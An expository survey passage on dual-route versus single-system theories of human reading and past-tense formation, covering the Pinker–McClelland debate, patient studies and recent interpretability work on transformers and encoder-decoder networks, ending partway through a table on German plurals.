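# Dual-route theories of human language processing and neural language models

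## Retrieval and computation: the two-route idea and the terms needed

According to dual-route theories of language, a person can process a word or phrase either by retrieving it whole from memory or by computing it from its parts, using separable mechanisms. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how people read words aloud. Researchers have since applied it to past-tense verbs and idioms, and more recently to neural language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and underlie today's chatbots.

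A speaker could retrieve "walked", "sang" or "kicked the bucket" from memory or build it, and the form alone does not show which. Anyone who knows "walk" and the ending -ed can build "walked", and the same procedure gives a past tense for a newly coined verb. But "walked" is also a common word, and a speaker who has heard it thousands of times may well have it stored whole. "Sang" does not come from adding -ed to "sing", which points to retrieval, though analogy with "rang" and "drank" might also play a part. "Kicked the bucket", meaning "died", is an idiom, a conventional phrase whose figurative meaning does not follow from its words. That meaning has to come from memory, yet the speaker still gives "kick" its regular past tense.

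The best-known two-route account of the past tense is the words-and-rules theory, in which people retrieve irregular forms from memory and produce regular ones with a rule. For idioms, the configuration hypothesis holds that people interpret the words literally until they have read enough of the phrase to recognize it. Both accounts draw substantially on earlier work on reading.

### Two routes from print to speech

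A skilled reader of English can pronounce both "yacht", whose spelling is a poor guide to its sound, and "zint", which is not a word. Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, explains these abilities with two procedures. The lexical route looks up a known word's pronunciation in the reader's mental lexicon, the store of words a person knows. The non-lexical route, which other writers call sublexical, applies rules that link letters or letter groups to speech sounds. "Zint" has no entry in the lexicon, so only the non-lexical route can pronounce it. "Yacht" needs the lexical route because the rules would make it rhyme with "matched". Either route can pronounce regular words such as "maid" and "cave", but the rules mispronounce "said" and "have".

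*DRC* (2001) turned this account into a computer program, the dual-route cascaded model. Both routes run on every string of letters, and their outputs combine at the level of speech sounds. The outputs conflict when the string is an irregular word, and the program takes time to resolve this. People are also slower to read irregular words aloud than regular ones, especially when the words are rare.

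Much of the motivation for the two-route idea came from people who lost part of their reading ability through brain damage. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) summarizes two opposite disorders. People with phonological dyslexia can read words but not nonwords, as if they had lost the sublexical route. People with surface dyslexia can read nonwords but regularize exception words, pronouncing SEW as "sue", as if they had lost the lexical route. One patient with surface dyslexia, KT, read regular words and nonwords almost normally but read only 47% of common irregular words and 26% of rare ones correctly.

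Such a pair of results is called a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs ability A more than ability B, and another kind impairs B more than A. The two results together are stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than either alone. If every patient had trouble with nonwords first, nonwords might simply be harder, so general damage would affect them first. A patient with the reverse pattern rules out that explanation, although critics dispute how far one can infer separate mechanisms from damage.

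Deep dyslexia has become a template for experiments on language models. Marshall and Newcombe (1966), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, described a patient, G.R., who was shot through the left side of his brain with his own gun in 1944. He read CANARY as "parrot", ANTIQUE as "vase" and GNOME as "pixie". Over two weeks, they asked him to read about two thousand single words. Among words with a clear part of speech, he read 45% of the nouns, 16% of the adjectives and 6% of the verbs correctly, and 69% of his errors on nouns were errors of meaning. He had no trouble repeating words he heard. He could also say the words he misread, since he read THUNDER as "storm" and STORM as "thunder".

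On a dual-route account, G.R. reached the meaning of CANARY from print but had no working link from its letters to its sounds. With such a link, the initial C alone would have ruled out the response "parrot". Marshall and Newcombe explained the error differently. They supposed that a reader retrieves a word's dictionary entry and then turns the entry into sound, and that G.R. failed at the second step. They reported no test with nonwords, so the evidence linking deep dyslexia to the sublexical route comes from later cases. Lambon Ralph and Graham (2000), in *Acquired Phonological and Deep Dyslexia*, list an almost complete inability to read nonwords among the features that usually occur together in deep dyslexia. G.R.'s lexical route was also impaired, since G.R. read only 6% of verbs, far fewer than an intact lexical route would allow. Phonological dyslexia is therefore a better example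 of selective loss.

### One network in place of two routes

Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, denied that exceptions and nonwords need separate mechanisms. They trained a network in which units for spelling connect to units for sound through a layer of "hidden" units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The network has no list of words and no rules, and it processes regular words, irregular words and nonwords through the same connections.

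In this single-system theory, one mechanism handles both regular and exceptional forms, which differ in degree. The theory is attractive because regularity in English does come in degrees. MINT follows the rules but its neighbor PINT breaks them, and people read a word faster and more accurately the more its neighbors are pronounced like it. This effect is expected in a network where similar words share connections, but an all-or-nothing rule does not predict it by itself.

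The 1989 network, however, read nonwords badly. Defenders of two routes took this as confirmation, since a system that had only memorized words would fail the same way. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, blamed the way the letters were coded. The old scheme represented each letter together with its neighbors, so the network had to learn the sound of L separately in LOG, GLAD and SPLIT. Their new network had one set of units for the consonants before the vowel, one for the vowel and one for the consonants after it, as well as 100 hidden units. It learned 99.9% of a set of roughly 3,000 words that included exceptions. The table gives the percentage of nonwords that received a regular pronunciation.

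| Nonwords | People | Seidenberg and McClelland | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like regular words (HEAN, from DEAN) | 93.8 | 60.5 | 94.2 |
| Like exceptions (HEAF, from DEAF) | 78.3 | 53.5 | 69.8 |
| From another study (FRANE) | 88.6 | 51.0 | 88.8 |

The gap in the middle row comes mostly from the scoring. A reader who pronounces GROOK to rhyme with "book" breaks the general rule but follows nearly every English word ending in -OOK. When the researchers accepted any pronunciation that occurs in a real word with the same ending, people scored 95.9% and the network 97.7%.

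The network might still have divided itself in two during training, with some hidden units handling exception words and others handling nonwords. To check, the researchers removed the hidden units one at a time and recorded which of 48 exception words and 48 matched nonwords showed a clear rise in error. Almost every unit contributed to both. Units that contributed to more exception words also tended to contribute to more nonwords (a correlation of 0.40), whereas a split would have produced a negative correlation. In effect, the researchers were using selective damage to search for separate routes, a method first tried on large language models three decades later.

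The result shows that one network can do both jobs, but not that people use one. Coltheart objects that readers easily tell "riddle" from "biddle", which is simple with a stored list of known words but hard for a network without word entries. Modelers have answered that real words evoke more meaning, but some patients with severe loss of word meaning still make the distinction normally. Plaut and colleagues found in 1996 that damaging a network of this kind to simulate brain damage gave only a limited account of surface dyslexia. A network that had learned to pronounce words with support from their meanings did better, and they concluded that meaning and sound both contribute to reading in a graded way. Supporters of the single-network view therefore also ended up with two pathways, though they still reject a sharp division between rules and stored exceptions.

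### Serial and parallel models

Among theories that do have two routes, the timing can differ. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, review the distinction for complex words, those made of a stem and affixes. In a parallel dual-route model, retrieval and computation are both active for every word. In a serial one, computation starts only when retrieval fails. Suppose a speaker has "walked" in memory. On a parallel model the speaker also assembles it from "walk" and -ed, and the two results agree. On a serial model the assembly never begins. A single-system model has no such order of events, because there is no second mechanism to call on. (Coltheart uses "serial" in another sense, for the way the sublexical route handles letters one after another from left to right.)

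Hofmann and colleagues argue that language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, are best understood as serial dual-route models, which either have stored the meaning of a complex word or must work it out from the word's pieces. They offer this as an interpretation of how such models are built, and they expect a continuum between storage and computation. Determining whether a given model has two mechanisms requires looking inside it.

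### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it handles as single units. Llama-2-7b, a model that Meta released in 2023, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of processing steps called layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and all later layers take their input from it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

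The dual-route cascaded model has two routes that its designers specified by hand. A transformer's heads and MLPs are all built to the same few patterns, and training alone determines what each does, so a researcher who believes in separate routes has to find them. Reaction times don't help, because an ordinary transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the word is easy or hard. The closest equivalent to "retrieval first, computation later" would be a difference between early and late layers.

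### Three ways of looking inside

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examines which attention heads copy a word as a whole and which copy it token by token. In an experiment with the word "waxwing", each prompt contains a run of random tokens, then "waxwing", a line break and the same random tokens again. Because language models are good at continuing a passage that has already occurred once, the model should now produce "waxwing" a second time, as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing".

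In activation patching, a researcher takes an internal activation from one run of the model and puts it in place of the corresponding activation in another run, to see what it causes. Feucht and colleagues made a second prompt with different random tokens in its first half, so that there was no "waxwing" to copy. They ran the model on it but replaced the output of a single head, at the position just before "w", with that head's output from the original prompt. Then they measured

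P("ax" with the patch) − P("ax" without the patch).

"Ax" is two tokens ahead of the patched position, so a head that raises its probability carries information about more than the next token, and perhaps about the whole word. Each head's score is the average of this change in probability over 1,024 names and phrases.

Ablation, or knockout, removes a component's contribution to see what fails. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or, as Feucht and colleagues did, to its average over unrelated text, which disturbs the rest of the model less. Their results show a double dissociation in Llama-2-7b. Without the heads that copy single tokens, the model could no longer repeat nonsense strings but could still translate words. Removing the heads that copy whole words impaired translation but not the copying of nonsense.

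A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a property from a model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at the last token of "waxwing" and many other words, and test whether a probe can distinguish words for birds from words for tools. Hofmann and colleagues did something similar when they predicted from BERT's vectors whether a word such as "superbizarre" is positive or negative, but they also adjusted BERT itself during training, so their test partly measures what BERT can learn. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but patching or ablation is needed to show that the model uses it.

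### What a claim of separate routes must show

First, retrieval and computation must depend on different components. These could be different heads, different layers, or heads for one and MLPs for the other. If the same components matter equally to both, as in the 1995 reading network, there is one system. A probe that finds "sang" and "walked" in different regions of a model's vector space does not show that there are two systems, because a single mechanism can produce well-separated outputs.

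Removing each set of components must also have a selective effect, impairing the forms that removing the other set spares. If ablating some heads ruins "sang" and spares "walked", those heads may store irregular forms. But irregular verbs may just be more fragile, so that ablating almost anything would hurt them first. Supporting the claim therefore requires a second set of components whose removal spares "sang" and ruins the past tense of new verbs. New verbs are a better test than "walked" because a model that has also stored "walked" could still produce it after losing the ability to compute past-tense forms.

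Finally, the division has to follow whether the material is regular or irregular, familiar or new, idiomatic or literal. Irregular verbs tend to be common, idioms tend to be predictable, and words differ in how many tokens they take up, so an apparent split between retrieval and computation may really be one between frequent and rare items, or short and long ones. Feucht and colleagues faced this problem with their two sets of heads, because there is more for whole-word copying to do when a word has several tokens. When they repeated the ablations on single-token words, the effects on translation and verbatim copying still differed, but by less.

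## The English past tense in people

English has about 180 irregular verbs, including the ten most common verbs in the language. Regular verbs add -ed. Regular and irregular forms both mark the past tense within one small system, which psychologists have used since the 1980s as their main test of whether people need one mechanism or two.

The argument began with children's mistakes. A young child first uses a few past-tense forms, mostly irregular and mostly correct, such as "came", "got" and "went". Later the same child starts to say "comed" or even "camed", before the correct irregular forms gradually return and coexist with -ed forms. While they are making these mistakes, children can also inflect made-up verbs. In a 1958 study by Jean Berko, children who saw a picture of a man "ricking" tended to say that yesterday he "ricked". Since children would not have heard "comed" or "ricked" from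 adults, researchers concluded that children work out a rule.

### A network with no rule in it

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that goes through the same stages without containing a rule or a list of words. It takes in the sounds of a verb's stem on 460 input units and produces the sounds of the past tense on 460 output units. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, without the hidden units that the later reading networks had.

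A word is an ordered string of sounds, but this network can represent it only by which units are on. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore broke each word into overlapping triples, so that "came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Covering every triple in English would take more than 40,000 units, and what the network learned about one triple would not carry over to similar ones, so they made each unit stand for a triple of sound features instead. One unit, for example, comes on whenever a vowel stands between two consonants that stop the airflow through the mouth, as k and m do. Each triple of sounds switches on 16 of these units. They also switched on most of the units that nearly matched, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sound like it.

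To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the active input units. This sum is its net input, and the chance that the unit turns on is

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold)/T)),

where T sets how random the response is. During training the correct past tense serves as the target. If a unit stays off when it should be on, the learning procedure raises its weights from the active input units by one and lowers its threshold by one. If a unit is on when it should be off, the procedure does the opposite.

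A toy network in the same chapter illustrates how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the pattern but swap 7 and 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, and after 20 exposures it got close to 90% of the output units right. They then trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds, the network was swapping the 7 in the exception too, because 17 of every 18 training examples pushed the weights that way. It began to accommodate the exception only when few errors remained on the regular patterns, by developing strong connections from units 1 and 4 to unit 7.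 After 500 rounds it was right nearly all the time.

The verb network behaved in the same way. The researchers first trained it on ten common verbs, eight irregular (such as "come", "go" and "take") and two regular ("look" and "live"). After ten rounds they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on the whole set for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell immediately. From about round 11 to round 30, the network produced forms such as "comed" more strongly than the correct ones. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. This fall and recovery is called a U-shaped learning curve.

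Like children, the network also regularized verbs such as "know" and "see" the most and verbs such as "feel" and "catch" the least. Both tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in t or d, as "hit" does.

After training, Rumelhart and McClelland tested the network on 86 verbs it had never encountered. More than 90% of the sound features in its output were correct. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", and for regular verbs it never preferred a wrong pronunciation of -ed over the right one (the three pronunciations are those in "liked", "loved" and "hated"). But it also produced "membled" for "mail" and "typeded" for "type". They concluded that a child does not have to decide whether a verb is regular or irregular, or whether to store its past tense or derive it, because one procedure covers every case.

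### The objections of Pinker and Prince

Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined the network in detail and rejected that conclusion. They began with its performance on 72 new regular verbs. For six of them, including "jump" and "pump", the network gave no response above the cutoff that Rumelhart and McClelland had set, and for another 18 it gave at least one wrong form above it. Pinker and Prince put the failure rate at 33%. In 12 of those 18 cases the correct form had also passed the cutoff, so a more generous count gives 60 successes out of 72. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave regular forms to invented verbs only 51% of the time, but children improve with age, and adults have no trouble with the past tense of "jump".

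Pinker and Prince argued that the network failed in these ways because it had nothing that stood for "any verb stem". A rule that adds -ed to a stem applies whatever the stem sounds like. The network had only learned which sounds go with which, so it could fail on a new verb too unlike the verbs it was trained on.

Other objections concern how the network codes words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which break down into the same set of triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It could also learn to reverse all words, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as it could learn to copy them, although no human language forms words by reversing them. These are faults of one coding scheme, and a better one might remove them. New coding largely fixed a similar weakness in the 1989 reading network.

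Words that sound alike but have different past tenses are a deeper problem, because a network that receives only sounds can't tell them apart. The past tense of "ring" is "rang", but the past tense of "wring" is "wrung". An army that surrounded a city "ringed" it, not "rang" it, and a baseball player whose fly ball was caught "flied out", not "flew out". Pinker and Prince argued that irregularity belongs to verb roots stored in memory, and that a verb that comes from a noun ("a ring", "a fly ball") has no such root, so it takes -ed however it sounds.

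McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), reply that meaning could explain why verbs that sound alike can have different past tenses. They cite experiments by Michael Ramscar with the invented verb "frink". When a story suggested that frinking was like drinking, people usually chose "frank" as the past tense, but they shifted toward "frinked" when the story suggested blinking. Whether they thought the verb came from a noun made no difference. A network that receives meanings as well as sounds could therefore give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. But meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because "come", "set" and "put" keep their irregular past tenses across dozens of meanings, as Pinker and Prince had already noted in response to an earlier proposal of this kind.

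Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network produced its U-shaped curve. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first training set and 80% of the second, and performance began to fall exactly at the switch. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this schedule by arguing that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know well, and that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech and found that about half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, with no rise before the errors began. The English plural is regular for nearly all common nouns from the start, yet one boy, Adam, said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots".

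A sudden increase in regular verbs therefore does not trigger the errors in children. Pinker and Prince thought the most likely trigger was the child's discovery that pairs like "go" and "went" are forms of the same verb. That discovery could come before either single-system learning or rule learning, so their finding is stronger evidence against the 1986 training schedule than against the single-system idea.

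### Words and rules

Pinker and his colleagues developed the alternative into the words-and-rules theory. In this theory, a speaker who needs a past tense starts from a particular verb in memory, not just its sound. Irregular past tenses are stored in memory as whole words. If the speaker recalls one, they use it instead of applying the rule. Otherwise, the rule adds a d sound to the stem, and general habits of English pronunciation adjust the result, giving a t sound in "liked" and an extra vowel in "hated". The same habits shape the plurals "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", so Pinker and Prince did not count these adjustments as part of the past-tense rule.

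A retrieved form stops the rule from applying, which is called blocking. In Pinker and Prince's notation, the general rule is Past(x) = x + ed and the specific one is Past(go) = went. Both cover the verb "go", but a verb normally has only one past tense, and the specific rule takes precedence when the two overlap.

Memory holds no irregular past tense for "walk", so the rule produces "walked". For "sing", memory supplies "sang", which blocks the rule from producing "singed". A child whose memory of "sang" is still weak will sometimes fail to retrieve it, and the rule then produces "singed" by default. The theory accounts for children's errors without any change in the verbs they hear, and the errors fade as the memory grows stronger.

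People sometimes give "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", although the verb has no entry in memory and the rule should give "splinged". To explain this, Pinker adopted an idea from his opponents and proposed that the memory for irregular forms is associative, much like a network. The pairs "cling" and "clung", "fling" and "flung", and "sting" and "stung" reinforce one another, and a new verb that resembles them can call up the same vowel change. The closer the resemblance, the more often people should make that change.

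Some descriptions of the theory have memory retrieval and the rule operate in sequence, while others have them operate in parallel and compete to produce the past tense. In both, a stored irregular form takes precedence over the rule.

The theory also offers a reason why irregular verbs follow patterns only loosely. "Blow", "grow", "throw" and "know" form a family, but "flow" and "glow" sound just like them and are regular, so speakers must learn the members one by one. Pinker and Prince argued that irregular forms survive only if they are easy to remember, either because they are very common or because they sound like other irregular forms. A speaker can also know an irregular verb much better than its past tense. "I'll forgo the pleasure" sounds natural, but "I forwent the pleasure" does not. The past tense of a rare regular verb sounds as natural as the verb itself, which one would expect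 if people compute regular past tenses instead of storing them.

### Children and the onset of the rule

McClelland and Patterson argued that if there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply to all stems alike, and brain damage should be able to destroy it while sparing the irregular forms. They concluded that the theory failed on all three points. They were parties to the dispute, since McClelland had helped to build the 1986 network.

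The case for sudden learning rests on recordings of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. Marcus and colleagues (1992) treated a child's first error like "comed" as the moment when the child acquires the rule. They reported that Adam's first such error fell within a three-month period in which the share of required regular past tenses that he marked rose from 0 to 100%. But the 100% is based on only eight occasions when Adam needed a regular past tense. James Hoeffner, who reanalyzed the recordings in 1996, pointed out that the error also fell within a six-month period in which the share rose from 24% to 44%. All three children went from marking very few verbs to marking most of them over about a year, and the timing of the first error did not help predict the rise.

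Gradual learning contradicts Pinker's later description of the child's discovery as a "Eureka" moment, but it is compatible with rules. In 1988, Pinker and Prince sketched a rule learner that proposes many candidate rules, such as "add t after a voiceless consonant", strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets them compete. They wanted to show that gradual strengthening and competition are not unique to neural networks. Such a learner would also start using -ed gradually.

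### Invented verbs and the German plural

Prasada and Pinker (1993) tested whether the regular past-tense rule applies regardless of how a verb sounds. They asked people to produce and judge past tenses for invented verbs that resembled existing verbs closely ("plip") or hardly at all ("ploamph"). Irregular past tenses were more acceptable the more the new verb sounded like existing irregular verbs. Regular past tenses were also more acceptable when the verb sounded like existing regular ones, but Prasada and Pinker attributed this to the oddity of stems like "ploamph". Once they subtracted people's ratings of the stems themselves, the effect for regular forms disappeared. Words-and-rules theory predicts this pattern, with similarity affecting memory but not the rule.

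McClelland and Patterson object that the subtraction may have removed a real effect, because participants were asked to judge the inflection, not the stem. Albright and Hayes (2003) avoided this problem by using only invented verbs that sound like good English words. They varied whether each verb belonged to an "island of reliability", a group of similar-sounding verbs that all form the past tense in the same way. One such island is the verbs that end in a sound like the sh in "rush" or the f in "laugh". The researchers' word list contains over 300 of these, all regular. People rated both regular and irregular past tenses higher when the verb came from an island. For regular forms, the effect remained after the researchers allowed for competition from irregular alternatives.

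This is strong evidence against a single rule that treats all stems alike. It is weaker evidence for a network, because Albright and Hayes explained their results with rules. Their model learns many rules, some broader than others, and scores each by its reliability, so a verb like "rush" can get support from a very reliable narrow rule as well as from the general one.

Another difficulty with English is that the regular pattern is also the most common, covering 86% of the 1,000 most common verbs. If people extend -ed to new verbs, they could be applying a default rule or simply following the majority. To separate these explanations, Marcus and colleagues (1995) studied German, which has several plural endings and uses -s for only a small fraction of nouns. They argued that -s is still the default, which speakers use whenever they can't get a plural from memory, and listed 21 such situations,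 including foreign words and proper names. If -s is the default despite being rare, its use with new words would be hard to explain by the number of nouns that take it.

McClelland and Patterson answer that German speakers do not use -s uniformly in these situations. Even in the 1995 experiment, results differed between invented nouns presented as foreign words and those presented as names, although only the default should have been available for both. Hahn and Nakisa (2000) tested a wider range of the 21 situations and found consistently high use of -s only with surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". The ending is also common on borrowed words that end in a full vowel. McClelland and Patterson conclude that speakers have learned to associate -s with particular kinds of word. The German plural does show that an ending can spread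 to new words without being common overall. Whether -s counts as a default depends on how much variation a default may show, and the original claim allowed for none.

### Patients and a damaged network

Patients showed a double dissociation, as they had in reading. Ullman and colleagues (1997) described a patient with damage toward the front of the left side of the brain, whose speech was halting and contained few word endings. Asked for past tenses, the patient gave the correct form for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones. The patient seemed to have lost the rule but kept most of the memorized forms. Patients who have lost knowledge of word meanings have more trouble with irregular verbs than with regular ones. According to words-and-rules theory, their brain damage affects the store of words but not the rule.

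Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999) built a single network to try to reproduce both patterns. It has units for speech input, units for speech output and, between them, units for meaning, with one meaning unit for each verb and one for past tense. They trained the network to map heard words to meanings, meanings to speech, and verbs to their past tenses. Damaging the meaning units impaired its performance most on irregular verbs, while damaging the units for speech sounds impaired it most on invented verbs.

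The unit for "take" helps the network treat that verb differently from "bake" and "fake", so irregular forms depend heavily on such units. An invented verb has no unit, so the network can rely only on its sound. The two kinds of damage therefore have opposite effects, even though no part of the network is reserved for regular or irregular verbs. As with the reading networks, the single system developed separate sources of information about sound and meaning, and a patient can lose one and keep the other.

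The score of 20% on regular verbs needed further explanation, because regular verbs are familiar and have meanings. McClelland and Patterson, working with Helen Bird and others, suggested that the regular forms were harder to say. In Ullman's test, the regular forms ended in 2.0 consonants on average, against 1.2 for the irregular forms. Bird and colleagues found ten patients with halting speech who did significantly better on irregular verbs, then retested them with regular and irregular forms matched for sound complexity. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

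| Task | Irregular, unmatched | Regular, unmatched | Irregular, matched | Regular, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37 | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| Repeating a heard word | 68 | 47 | 65 | 64 |
| Reading a word aloud | 44 | 24 | 41 | 27 |

After the matching, the advantage for irregular verbs disappeared in production and repetition. The patients had originally had the same trouble when they repeated regular forms, which also seems to suggest that the problem was not specific to inflection, since repeating "walked" does not require inflecting "walk". The difference in reading remained after the matching. Bird and colleagues attributed it to past tenses such as "ground" and "rose", which are also names of concrete things and so may be easier to read. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact.

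Two other groups had seemed to show a selective loss of the rule. Ullman and colleagues reported that people with Parkinson's disease did worse on regular verbs, but McClelland and Patterson note that the regular verbs in the list made for the retest began with more consonants. Given invented verbs, the patients often got the stem wrong, saying "pragged" for "plagged", but they added the right ending 91% of the time. Early reports suggested that members of a large family known as KE who carry a defect in a single gene had special trouble with regular forms. A later, better controlled study of ten regular and ten matched irregular verbs found that the affected members had substantial and equal trouble with both.

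These results leave much less evidence that brain damage can take away only the rule. Researchers agree that the opposite pattern occurs, in which damage impairs irregular verbs most, but both theories predict it. The broader question of what a double dissociation can establish in principle also applies to language models.

### Regular forms in memory

In its strictest form, words-and-rules theory also implies that people do not store "walked". The time they need to recognize "walked" should then depend on how common the verb "walk" is in all its forms, and how common "walked" itself is should make no further difference. Alegre and Gordon (1999) tested this by asking people to decide whether strings of letters were English words. Among regular forms that occur more than about six times per million words, people recognized the more common ones faster, which suggests that they do store these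 forms. Among rarer regular forms, frequency had no such effect.

Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997) found something similar for regular plurals in Dutch. Some nouns occur more often in the plural than in the singular, and people recognized the plurals of these nouns faster than the plurals of other nouns that were equally common overall. The researchers explained their results with a parallel dual-route model.

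Supporters of two routes can accept that people store regular forms such as "walked" in memory, as they do irregular forms such as "sang", provided that speakers can still compute the past tense of a new or rare verb. The storage of regular forms therefore does not settle the argument in favor of a single system.

### What each side conceded

By the early 2000s the two sides had moved closer together than their rhetoric suggested. Pinker had accepted that memory for irregular verbs works much like a network, in which similar verbs make one another easier to remember, so the real dispute was over regular forms. McClelland and Patterson agreed that the 1986 network had been too simple, that an adequate one would need meanings and a better treatment of sounds, and that nobody had yet built the complete model. They also accepted that a network must be able to come very close to a categorical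 rule, because English has fully regular endings such as the -ing in "walking".

Their larger concession about rules was that experiments might not be able to distinguish a network from a model whose rules grow stronger gradually, apply with some probability, depend on sound and meaning, and work alongside knowledge of individual words. They added that such a model would no longer be Pinker's theory, and they would treat its rules as a summary of what the connections do.

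The remaining disagreement is partly about the irregular verbs. Of the 181 that Pinker and Prince listed, 59% have a past tense ending in t or d, as regular past tenses do. "Kept", for example, is "keep" with a regular t and a different vowel. McClelland and Patterson call this partial resemblance to regular verbs quasi-regularity. They find it to some degree in 177 of the 181 verbs, if only because most of the stem's sounds survive, as in "sing" and "sang". In a single network, "kept" can use most of the connections that produce "peeped". On words-and-rules theory, "kept" comes from memory alone, so the resemblance of its t to the regular ending plays no part in how speakers produce it. Pinker and Prince attribute patterns among the irregular verbs partly to the history of English. That history can explain how the forms arose, but not whether speakers today use the resemblance.

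Supporters of rules could still argue that an adult can add -ed to a stem unlike any other verb. This is easy to explain if the mind has a symbol for "any stem" and harder if it has only learned connections between sounds. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but found that the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language. Researchers have since tested larger networks on invented verbs, and the networks have had mixed success at matching human judgments, according to the survey of earlier work in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney).

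## Inflection and word formation in neural networks

Three decades after the first past-tense network, researchers returned to the problem with far better networks. These learn the past tense of nearly every English verb, regular or irregular, which resolves most of the earlier criticisms of performance. It is much harder to tell whether they use one mechanism or two.

### The past tense revisited

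*Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reopened the debate with an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One network, the encoder, takes in the sounds of a verb in order. A second, the decoder, produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the encoder's output at each step. The probability of a past tense form is the product of the probabilities of its sounds, each given the sounds before it, and the probability of stopping at the end. Because the network receives the sounds in order, it does not need the overlapping triples of sounds used in the 1986 network.

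The researchers used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a fifth of the verbs out of training. After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network gave the correct past tense for 99.9% of the regular ones and 97.6% of the irregular ones. On unseen test verbs, it was right for 98.9% of regular verbs and 28.6% of irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is no surprise, since a person who had never met "throw" could not know that its past tense is "threw". All errors on irregular verbs were regularizations such as "throwed", and the network produced no blends such as "ated". Most of the unseen irregular verbs it got right, such as "retell" and "sling", closely resembled training verbs.

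Kirov and Cotterell also kept the training verbs the same throughout, which avoids the objection to the 1986 training schedule. They saw no overall U-shaped curve, but individual verbs did switch between correct and incorrect past tenses, as some researchers have reported for children. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" after 5 passes through the training verbs, "clung" after 11 and "clinged" again after 14, before it settled on "clung".

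In Albright and Hayes's 2003 experiment, people gave past tenses for invented verbs. For "rife", some said "rifed" and a few said "rofe". The rank correlation between the network's probabilities and people's answers was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Albright and Hayes's own rule-based model reached 0.35 and 0.36.

That advantage depended partly on chance. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of the network with different random starting weights, half of them on a slightly larger set of verbs. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The 2018 network was at the high end of both ranges.

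Corkery and colleagues then treated 50 copies of the network as 50 participants and pooled their answers. The correlation with the human data was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The pooled networks also produced too many irregular forms, most often giving "chound" as the past tense of "chind", for example. The older rule model fit the human data better on six of eight measures. Training for only 10 passes raised the average correlations to 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones, but those networks got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right, while adult speakers know these verbs.

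### German plurals

German plurals are a better test of how a network treats new words than the English past tense, because no plural ending covers a majority of German nouns. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half of the nouns rhyme with real ones ("Bral", "Spert") and half do not ("Plaupf", "Fnöhk"). If German has a default ending for nouns that resemble nothing in memory, people should use it more often for the nouns that don't rhyme. The researchers gave the same nouns to 25 copies of an encoder-decoder trained on about 8,700 real plurals. The table shows the percentage of answers with each ending.

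| Ending | People, rhyming | People, non-rhyming | Network, rhyming | Network, non-rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

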